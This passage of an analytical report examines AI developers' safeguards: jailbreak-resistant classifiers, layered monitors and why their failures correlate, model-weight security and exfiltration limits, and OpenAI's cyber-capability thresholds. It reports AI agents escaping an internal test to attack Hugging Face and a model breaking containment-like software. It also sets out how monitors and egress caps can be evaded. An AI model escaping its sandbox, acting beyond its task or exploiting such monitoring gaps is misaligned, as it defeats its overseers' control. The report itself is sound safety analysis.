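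With better training methods and the same list of forbidden uses, the refusal rate fell to about 1.74%. The version that Sharma and colleagues presented as practical had a narrower list that covered only chemical weapons. It refused over 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, while Claude without classifiers refused 14%. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post about the paper, reports that this version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant increase. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

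Anthropic then invited the public to try to get a system of this kind to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, taking 50 hours on average. Anthropic used different classifiers for Claude Opus 4. They were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic warned that they might be easier to beat.

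In Anthropic's tests before release, those classifiers blocked 64.6% of a public set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test. A classifier with a narrow target should let some of these questions through, because both sets leave out the most dangerous material. The classifiers blocked all of the material from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning. They also stopped 98.3% of attacks that had extracted harmful detail from an early version of the system, compared with 93.1% for the classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of testing.

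*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest published figures and describes three changes to the system. The older output classifier checked only the answer, which can look harmless without the question, so the new one checks both together. A first stage that needs less computation now screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to this classifier. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. In the paper's example for an open model, Google's Gemma 3, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

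The researchers ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it needed 3.5% as much computing power as the previous classifiers, which adds about 1% to what the model itself uses. Testers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

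| System | Weapons covered | Result against attacks | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (published January 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | No full set of answers in over 3,000 hours | About 44% | Not given |
| Practical version (January 2025) | Chemical | Over 95% of automated attempts refused | 0.38% more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
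| Classifiers tested for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Biological | 98.3% of attacks from earlier testing stopped | Not given | "Moderate" |
| Rebuilt system (January 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | One serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% | About 1% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported improvement. The drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the gain, because Cunningham and colleagues' own build of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Two intermediate versions refused fewer harmless requests than the final one.

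The gain in robustness is plausible, but the evidence for it rests on very few flaws. Testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers also had different questions and were paid differently for the later systems.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the classifiers refuse 500 of every million requests. If ten of those million were dangerous and the classifiers stopped all ten, the other 490 refusals would be of harmless requests. These mistakes would mostly not fall on users at random. In the retraining experiment, the false-alarm rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so the classifiers could be a nuisance to working biologists while most customers never notice them.

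Anthropic has since made refusals less disruptive for users. When a classifier stops a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to an attacker, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A company can set its classifiers more strictly if users whose requests are stopped still get an answer from a weaker model.

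### How OpenAI protects ChatGPT agent

OpenAI sorted biological content into three levels. The first is weapons-related help with hardly any legitimate use. The second, high-risk dual use, is any meaningful help with designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even when the purpose is a vaccine. The third is general explanation that would not let anyone do laboratory work. OpenAI trained its AI agent to refuse all requests at the first level and never to give detailed, actionable help at the second. Because the second level includes much ordinary research, these restrictions cover more than Anthropic's classifiers, which target a narrow range of content.

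Two automatic monitors check all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier first flags text about biology. A slower reasoning model then assigns the flagged text to one of the three levels and determines whether the user may see it.

In addition to these monitors, OpenAI searches conversations for people who repeatedly attempt misuse. Software flags accounts, specialists in biological threats review them, and OpenAI bans users who seem to be working towards a weapon. It tries to stop them returning under another account, and in extreme cases it may tell the police. To test this process, OpenAI ran two days of its testers' traffic through it, and staff reviewed and banned every active tester's account. This was a useful check, though the testers were attacking the system heavily and had little reason to hide.

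The company has a bug bounty and a repair team much like Anthropic's. It was also building a trusted access programme for vetted users in fields such as biodefence. Users in the programme get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system still blocks help with weapons.

OpenAI published the recall and precision of each monitor. Recall is the share of targeted content that the monitor catches. Precision is the share of flagged content that the monitor was meant to catch.

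| Protection | Tested on | Recall or safe answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Hard prompts from testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe | Not applicable |
| Trained refusals | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe | Not applicable |
| First monitor: is this biology? | A sample resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Second monitor: is this dangerous? | Deliberately difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

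A false alarm by the first monitor only triggers a second check, but a false alarm by the second can block a legitimate user. About 35 of every 100 items the second monitor flagged in the test were false alarms. OpenAI tuned both monitors for recall and accepted that they would sometimes stop safe uses. The rate of such blocks in everyday traffic must be much lower than the test suggests, because the test consisted of borderline cases and past failures, but OpenAI gave no figure for it. OpenAI also did not report in the system card how much computing the monitors use.

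Outside testers found weaknesses in early versions. The UK AI Security Institute identified seven universal attacks, which OpenAI patched. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses but judged the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a similar way.

### Why two layers may be little better than one

Both companies use the term "defense in depth", meaning an attack has to get through several protections in turn. This helps less if the protections fail on the same attacks.

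Suppose a model's trained refusals miss 10% of attacks, and a classifier behind them also misses 10%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the refusals and 10 of those get past the classifier, or 1% of the total. This is the usual argument for layering safeguards, and it depends on the assumption that the 100 attacks that beat the refusals are no harder for the classifier to catch than the other 900.

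They may well be harder. Suppose that the classifier misses 40 of those 100 and 60 of the other 900. It still misses 100 in 1,000, so its advertised failure rate is still 10%, but now 40 attacks get through both layers, or 4%. If it misses exactly the attacks that the refusals missed, the second layer adds nothing and 10% get through. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

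If two layers of safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. That chance is 1% with no correlation, 4% with a correlation of one third, and 10% with perfect correlation.

The most useful measure of a second layer of safeguards is how often it fails on attacks that beat the first. Sharma and colleagues come close to measuring this. They replayed a sample of their testers' prompts against the system as they added one layer after another. An unprotected model gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts, because many testers had reworded the questions until the answers were no longer very harmful. Trained refusals lowered this to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%. The input classifier therefore let through about one in seven of the attacks that beat the refusals,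 and the output classifier let through one in four of those that remained. These rates already reflect any weaknesses the layers share, at least on that sample. But a real attacker keeps changing the prompt until one version gets through every layer, which makes the layers more likely to fail together.

Layers that work differently should share fewer weaknesses, and there is some evidence that they do. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that their detectors gave to the same attacks. The probe, which uses the model's internal numbers, agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers of different sizes agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. They chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which slightly inflates all of the results, although equal weights worked almost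 as well for the best pair.

OpenAI's second monitor checks only what the first has labelled as biology, so anything the first misses gets past both. If the second monitor does equally well on whatever the first passes to it, the pair's catch rate is the product of their individual rates, 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%. The model's trained refusals are a separate layer, and they failed on 12.1% of the hardest prompts. If refusal failures were independent of monitor failures, about 2.4% of such prompts (0.121 × 0.196) would get a harmful answer past both layers.

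That figure is only a rough guide. OpenAI measured each part on different material and chose especially difficult cases for the second monitor, which makes the estimate too high for everyday attacks. The monitors also get several chances to catch an attack in one conversation. But assuming that the parts fail independently makes the estimate too low. FAR.AI gave a reason to doubt that assumption, warning that the agent's defences relied heavily on one kind of monitoring, which could become a single point of failure.

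Developers again assume independence when they estimate how much harm their safeguards prevent. Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a chain of steps. They supposed that an attacker as good as their best tester would get a detailed answer at 60% of the steps and partial information at the rest. In a ten-step project that needed a detailed answer at every step, the attacker would get all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). They concluded that safeguards could cut uplift by several orders of magnitude in long projects, and called the model illustrative. But a jailbreak that works on one step is likely to work on the next. In the extreme case, where it works on every step or on none, the chance of getting every answer stays at 60% however long the project is.

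### Whether the protections are enough

Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that their protections were sufficient. Critics say the companies asserted this more than they demonstrated it, and much in the standards supports that criticism.

Anthropic's policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Because nobody can confidently estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack is, Anthropic adopted a "largely qualitative" reading, under which it had to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that others might read the standard as covering every path or requiring safeguards that never fail. It replied that the policy also required fast repairs, which would make no sense if safeguards could never fail. That is a fair argument against requiring perfection, but it does not establish how large an obstacle must be to count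 as significant. Anthropic also set out its reading of the standard in the same report in which it declared the standard met.

OpenAI's framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI claimed that with the safeguards on, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had studied. Elsewhere it accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release, but argued that the risk was small enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, anyone using one would risk a ban, and the company would fix the flaw. The evidence fits the second claim much better than the first.

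Both arguments depend on how quickly jailbreaks are fixed. Anthropic expected a publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreak to be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days, but did not show how it arrived at this estimate. If a fix takes five days on average, the estimate implies that such a jailbreak appears no more than once every 25 to 50 days. An attacker whose project took eight weeks would have about six to eleven days of open access. Anthropic considered that too little for someone who needs steady advice, but admitted that it could not be confident, because a person might get most of the benefit from a short burst of help early on and then work alone.

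The companies' strongest evidence for their safeguards is that a jailbreak often makes a model's answers worse. Anthropic tested this with 24 people who had a scientific or technical background but no experience of biology. They were split into three groups of eight and asked to plan how to acquire a virus. One group used only the internet, one had an unprotected model, and one had a protected model with a jailbreak that an expert had prepared. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the internet group, even though technical problems led to it getting a third day. The group with the unprotected model did much better than both.

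Anthropic warned against assuming that the same holds for other jailbreaks, and its later research supports that warning. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. One attack lowered its score to 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four options. Another lowered it less, to 49%. The researchers thought that attackers could probably find methods that reduced the model's performance less.

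OpenAI's equivalent test was weaker. Contractors without a background in biology took two one-hour quizzes about dangerous biological agents, one using ChatGPT agent with its safeguards and one without the agent. They scored 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on the first subject, and 36.9% and 37.8% on the second. OpenAI took these results as reassurance that novices could not piece together dangerous help from harmless-looking answers. But it had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and hour-long quizzes are little guide to what the attacker in its own threat model could do over weeks or months.

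The patched attacks are also hard to interpret. Finding and closing seven universal attacks made the agent safer, but it does not show how long an eighth would take to find. When OpenAI released the agent, it was still promising to send the institute the updated system for more testing. Teran, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the company in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for acting before it had proof and for publishing so much about its tests. She still left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet trusted users and how fast it could detect a real attacker.

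On balance the critics are right that neither company showed its safeguards to be sufficient, since neither had said beforehand what result would count as failure, but the results are still valuable. Before these safeguards, anyone could find a working universal jailbreak for most models with an internet search. Against Anthropic's classifiers, skilled and well-paid testers needed dozens of hours, and most of them failed. That is a serious obstacle for beginners, the people the thresholds describe. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also suggests that an imperfect defence was probably good enough in 2025, because even models without these classifiers gave novices no detectable advantage in completing the core tasks.

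The same evidence supports the releases of 2026 less strongly. Anthropic's concern with Claude Mythos 5 extends to well-resourced attackers, who can pay for expert time. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version just before the final system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

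## Protecting the model weights

Classifiers, monitoring and account bans work only when the model runs on computers that its developer controls, so they can't stop a thief who has a copy of the weights. The stolen model would keep its trained refusals, but the thief can retrain it until it stops refusing. Anthropic conceded in a footnote to its 2025 policy that such retraining was probably easy, and that a model with published weights might therefore never pass the company's tests for misuse.

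Theft is also permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI relied on fixing jailbreaks quickly, but neither could recall a stolen copy. The thief could get help from it indefinitely, and if the thief posted the weights online, so could anyone else.

### Whom the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop

The security half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy's list of these attackers included politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state-sponsored hackers who attack many targets at once with known techniques.

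Anthropic did not aim to protect the weights from state programmes that target it specifically, for example by inventing a new method of attack or recruiting one of its staff. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-like resources, which can exploit software flaws nobody else knows about. It reasoned that a model at this level should add little to what such attackers can already do. This is plausible for biological weapons, since a government that wants one can hire experts. But a government might steal a model for other purposes, such as commercial advantage, and then guard its copy badly.

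### How the controls work together

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3 and outlined the main ones. To see how they work together, suppose a criminal gang emails an engineer a document that contains malware. The engineer opens it, but the malware doesn't start because company laptops run only approved programs. Anthropic claims only that this control, which it calls binary allowlisting, blocks less sophisticated malware, so suppose the gang tries again with more sophisticated malware and takes over the laptop.

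The gang now has the engineer's access, but under two-party control that access does not include the weights. Anyone who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission soon expires. The gang could instead try to plant a flaw in the code that guards the weights. Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes to that code, a cryptographic signature on every change and a named team responsible for the most sensitive parts. Claude helps review routine changes.

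Anthropic collects security records in one place and scans them automatically for unusual activity. Its October 2024 plans also included fake model weights as traps, since no honest employee would have a reason to open them. To slow attackers who reach the real weights and try to copy them out, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

Anthropic acknowledged that companies that take security seriously already use most of these measures. It considered the limit on outgoing data (egress) the unusual one, and described its own version as preliminary. Its list of remaining work included reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some employees or systems were evidently still exempt from some controls.

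Under the standard, Anthropic also expected 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. It reported 5.2%, which only just met the requirement. A year earlier it had put the share at about 8%, though it may have counted differently.

### What a limit on outgoing data buys

Anthropic has not published the size of its models or its limit on how much data can leave its systems, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours, overnight while the staff are away. If the company let only 20 gigabytes a day leave the system, the same theft would take 100 days.

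The delay helps only if someone notices the theft. Suppose the company has a 3% chance of detecting it on each day of copying. A thief who finishes in one night escapes 97% of the time, but one who needs 100 days escapes only about 5% of the time (0.97 to the hundredth power), because the company has 100 chances to detect the copying.

The thief can respond by storing each weight less precisely, which might shrink the file to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality. That would cut the theft to 25 days and raise the chance of escape to about 47%. Limits that apply to each connection separately are weaker still, since a thief using five connections could take 100 gigabytes a day. The calculation also assumes that each day brings a new chance of detection. If the thief has found a route that the company does not monitor at all, slowing the theft does not make detection more likely.

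The company also has to set the cap high enough for ordinary customer traffic. A service that sends 100 million 2-kilobyte answers a day transmits 200 gigabytes, and a thief who could disguise stolen data as a tenth of that traffic could take the whole 20 gigabytes in a day. The cap therefore works best on systems that hold weights but do not serve customers. Anthropic said it expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of its network. It added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

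### The change eight days before launch

Until May 2025, the security standard covered risks from nearly all of Anthropic's employees. Version 2.1 of the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign government. Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk".

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. It still listed employees among the attackers to stop, but a rewritten footnote required robust controls only against "basic insider risk". The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state.

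Anthropic defined an insider's sophistication by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to "systems that process model weights", while a sophisticated insider has permanent access to them or can request temporary access. Two-party control is itself a way to request temporary access to the weights, so on a plain reading, everyone entitled to use that control falls outside the standard.

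In the change log, Anthropic gave a reason for the change at each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. In the biological scenarios, it argued, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft, so the few employees able to steal the weights make little difference. The other threshold, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic thought the main danger there was sabotage by the AI system itself from inside the company, which does not depend on theft. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates.

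Critics said Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard just before having to meet it. They noted that the company had not said how many employees had access to the systems in question, and that the number could include much of its technical staff. They also doubted that the company could be highly protected against criminals without the old requirement, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. The standard also had to protect every model up to the next threshold, including one that could do a researcher's work. A rival or hostile government that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own AI development.

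Some critics suspected that Anthropic changed the old requirement because the company had not met it. They had no direct evidence and accepted that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too costly to keep. Anthropic did not publish enough for outsiders to settle the question.

Calling the change "quiet" is only half fair, because Anthropic published the new text, a marked-up comparison with the old one and its reasons. Calling it "minor" is harder to defend, because the standard went from covering most insider risk to covering only employees without access, who are the least able to steal anything. In its argument about biological risk, Anthropic also compared the number of possible thieves with the number of possible jailbreakers, although one thief who posts the weights online can supply everyone. The practical effect may still have been small, since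 two-party control makes theft harder for the people the standard stopped covering, and Anthropic said at launch that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. However, it was no longer obliged to have those defences in place before releasing a model.

### Who counts as an insider

The new wording caused a second dispute that November. Anthropic had promised to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres hold copies of them, and physical access makes a computer very hard to defend. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that an executive at one of these companies could order staff to take the weights from machines in the company's own buildings.

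Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. He later said the May change addressed the concern. Another Anthropic employee, Holden Karnofsky, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, including staff at a partner company. Habryka thought almost nobody would read the word that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access.

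Habryka did not think the arrangement was especially reckless. He put the chance that any of the three companies would try such a theft within a year at about 6%. But six months after the change, informed readers and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about whom the standard covered. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer text, and that he had come to doubt whether the policy should go into so much detail.

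### What OpenAI disclosed

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had invested significantly in protecting its unreleased weights, including against insiders. In July, it released ChatGPT agent with a system card that described, in two short paragraphs, the security controls its framework required for a High model. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI said that extra controls reduced the risk of someone stealing a "helpful-only" version, which has no trained refusals.

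| | Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI, for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | A list of those covered and those left out | "Adversaries" |
| Controls | More than 100, with the main ones described | Access control, hardened infrastructure, egress controls, monitoring |
| Security staff | 5.2% of employees | Teams for detection and response, threat intelligence and insider risk, without numbers |
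| Claim about its own standard | ASL-3 security implemented | No explicit claim that the controls meet the High standard |
| Outside checks mentioned | Security certifications, audits of the early design, simulated attacks | None |

Critics could accuse Anthropic of narrowing its standard because it had written down which attackers it meant to stop. OpenAI named no attackers, so nobody could show that it had failed to stop those it had in mind or had quietly excluded some of them later.

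Outsiders could not check either company's security directly. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a classifier, and the companies pay people who succeed. But an uninvited attempt to steal the weights is a crime, so the public has to rely on auditors and testers whom the company chooses. Certifications such as SOC 2 show that an auditor has examined a company's controls, not that those controls would stop a determined gang from stealing the weights. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed description of the defences would help attackers, and OpenAI reserved the right to redact or summarise what it discloses. But this does not justify withholding an auditor's overall verdict on whether the company meets its own standard.

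### RAND's levels and the next step up

Anthropic's policy listed *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, among the guidance the company would follow where appropriate. The report grades security by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

| Security Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
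| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

RAND models an attacker at SL4, its second-highest security level, as about 100 people working for a year with $10 million. At SL5, the highest level, the attacker is about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion.

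ASL-2, which was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, resembles SL2. ASL-3 is close to SL3 except on insiders. RAND made reducing insider threats a key goal of SL3, but Anthropic excluded the most dangerous of those threats from ASL-3. Anthropic expected its next standard, ASL-4, to protect against theft by states, which would put it at about SL4 or above.

RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 at the time, because some of the necessary technology did not exist in usable form. A developer would need hardware that lets a model answer questions but never releases the weights, much as a bank's security chip uses a secret key without revealing it. It would also need completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on the data that can leave them. These measures would take years to develop, and a company would probably need help from government security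 agencies. They also conflict with how companies sell AI, which involves keeping copies of the weights in many data centres connected to the internet.

### Security commitments in 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 still commits the company to ASL-3 security whatever its competitors do, but makes stronger protection a recommendation to the whole industry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that the policy requires protection against insider threats and recommends that developers guard against everyone up to the chief executive. The policy names SL4 as the level to aim for. Anthropic thus restored some of what it had removed in May 2025, though the most demanding part is only a recommendation.

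Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to RAND's levels. Its 2025 framework recommended only SL2 for a model that crosses the first biological threshold, and reserved SL3 and SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI adopted its most detailed security measures of 2026 for GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability.

Anthropic's original reason for leaving out the strongest attackers has weakened. Claude Mythos 5 could help even well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were off, and stealing the weights is one way to remove those safeguards.

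## OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, from High to Critical

A stolen model is dangerous because the thief can remove its safeguards. A model that is good at breaking into computers can also do damage by itself while its developer is still training and testing it. OpenAI had to deal with this problem in 2026, when it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time in February and declared another one Critical in September.

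### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold

OpenAI's framework classifies a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. A model could do this by automating an entire attack against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, fell below OpenAI's High threshold, but OpenAI predicted in its system card that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". The next such model, GPT-5.2-Codex, also fell below High, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*.

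On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. It gave almost the same reason as it had for treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, but it could not rule that out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the crossing as fact in an X post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High.

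OpenAI's tests for this threshold included CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued flaws, and an internal set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. By September OpenAI had retired both because its models were scoring near the maximum. Tests like these can show that a model might be able to automate real operations, but not that it can, because real targets have defenders who respond. A precautionary finding was therefore reasonable.

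OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials. Automated classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The company expected this to affect a very small share of traffic. Anthropic later used a similar fallback for biology requests to Claude Fable 5. OpenAI also set up trusted access for security professionals and used threat intelligence to find abusers. The release drew complaints that OpenAI had not followed its own framework, but the company kept this general approach for later models up to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also assessed as High.

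### A danger that begins before release

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days (flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits, or programs that take advantage of those flaws, at every level of severity and without human help. The second is to devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

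OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two dangers that the company had to control at this level. People could use the model maliciously, and the model could take harmful actions that nobody asked for, either during internal development or after release.

The biological crossings involved only the first danger, misuse. A chatbot with expertise in virology can do harm only through a person with a laboratory, who usually gets access only when the company releases the model. OpenAI's framework therefore let training and staff use continue behind security controls while the company finished its safeguards against misuse. A model that can hack needs only a computer and a network connection to do harm, and its developer routinely gives it a computer and sometimes a connection too. The framework therefore requires protections for a Critical model during development as well.

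Cyber capabilities can also be tested more directly than biological ones. Researchers can run an exploit on a copy of the target and see whether it works. Nobody can safely test whether a novice with a chatbot could make a biological weapon, so Anthropic and OpenAI relied on written plans and quizzes. This is probably one reason OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding about Astra in 25 days, while Anthropic was still unsure about the biology threshold nine months after releasing Claude Opus 4.

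### What OpenAI stopped in August

OpenAI imposed the first holds before it had formed a view about Astra. In July, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running in its research clusters on any job where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code and then reviewed the jobs one by one.

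OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause covered some of Astra's training. The company used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring.

On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened its controls by isolating test environments, restricting network access and strengthening protection for the model weights, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. According to *OpenAI slows release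 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that "a significant number" of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold while it looked to smaller runs for more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

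| What OpenAI stopped | Reason given | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which leading models could run code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI restored code execution in limited form "fairly quickly" and reviewed other jobs individually |
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Hardening of its systems after the incident | Two weeks |
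| Internal Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Possible Critical capability | From 7 August, until each job met the controls |
| Its largest planned training run | Higher standards for the training environment and for evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | The same | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which is believable given how many jobs it had to move. But only one of the holds, the pause on internal Astra work, followed directly from the threshold finding. The two-week training pause began with the Hugging Face incident, although OpenAI's August post cited both the incident and the finding as reasons for slowing down.

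Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, and that its framework committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI was still saying only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The framework's 2025 text required a halt only until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, rather than until the model was safe.

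### The evidence that Astra is Critical

On 1 September OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The details are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Astra's ExploitBench score is its most striking result and also the least reliable. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working exploits. It gives partial credit for intermediate steps and counts the best results from five attempts. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting, but the flaws were old enough that its training data may have described some of them. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

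OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again took full control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its exploits. Astra could not have memorized those two flaws, so this smaller test is better evidence than the perfect score.

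OpenAI's security experts then tested Astra on widely used software that its makers had hardened against attack. They gave it a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also attacked the core of an operating system, going from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the product names and reported the flaws to the maintainers.

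Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran its own evaluations. The table includes its results alongside two more of OpenAI's tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (run by OpenAI) | Work out how a program behaves without its source code, in four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
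| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attack scenarios at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Sandbox Bench is the most worrying of these for OpenAI's own operations, since all but one of its flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI pointed out that further layers of containment surround this software, so it does not depend on any of it alone. Those layers are reassuring if a model finds a single flaw, but less so if it is good at finding one after another.

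Whether these results meet the definition depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. Irregular's tests included successful attacks on browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database, but none on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts reported success against one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, but two products are not many, and outsiders can't judge how well protected they were without knowing which they were. The published evidence supports the finding as a judgement about Astra's capabilities, but doesn't prove that Astra fully meets the definition. Astra adapted its browser attack so quickly that waiting for more examples would not have justified delaying the stronger safeguards.

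### Safeguards against malicious users

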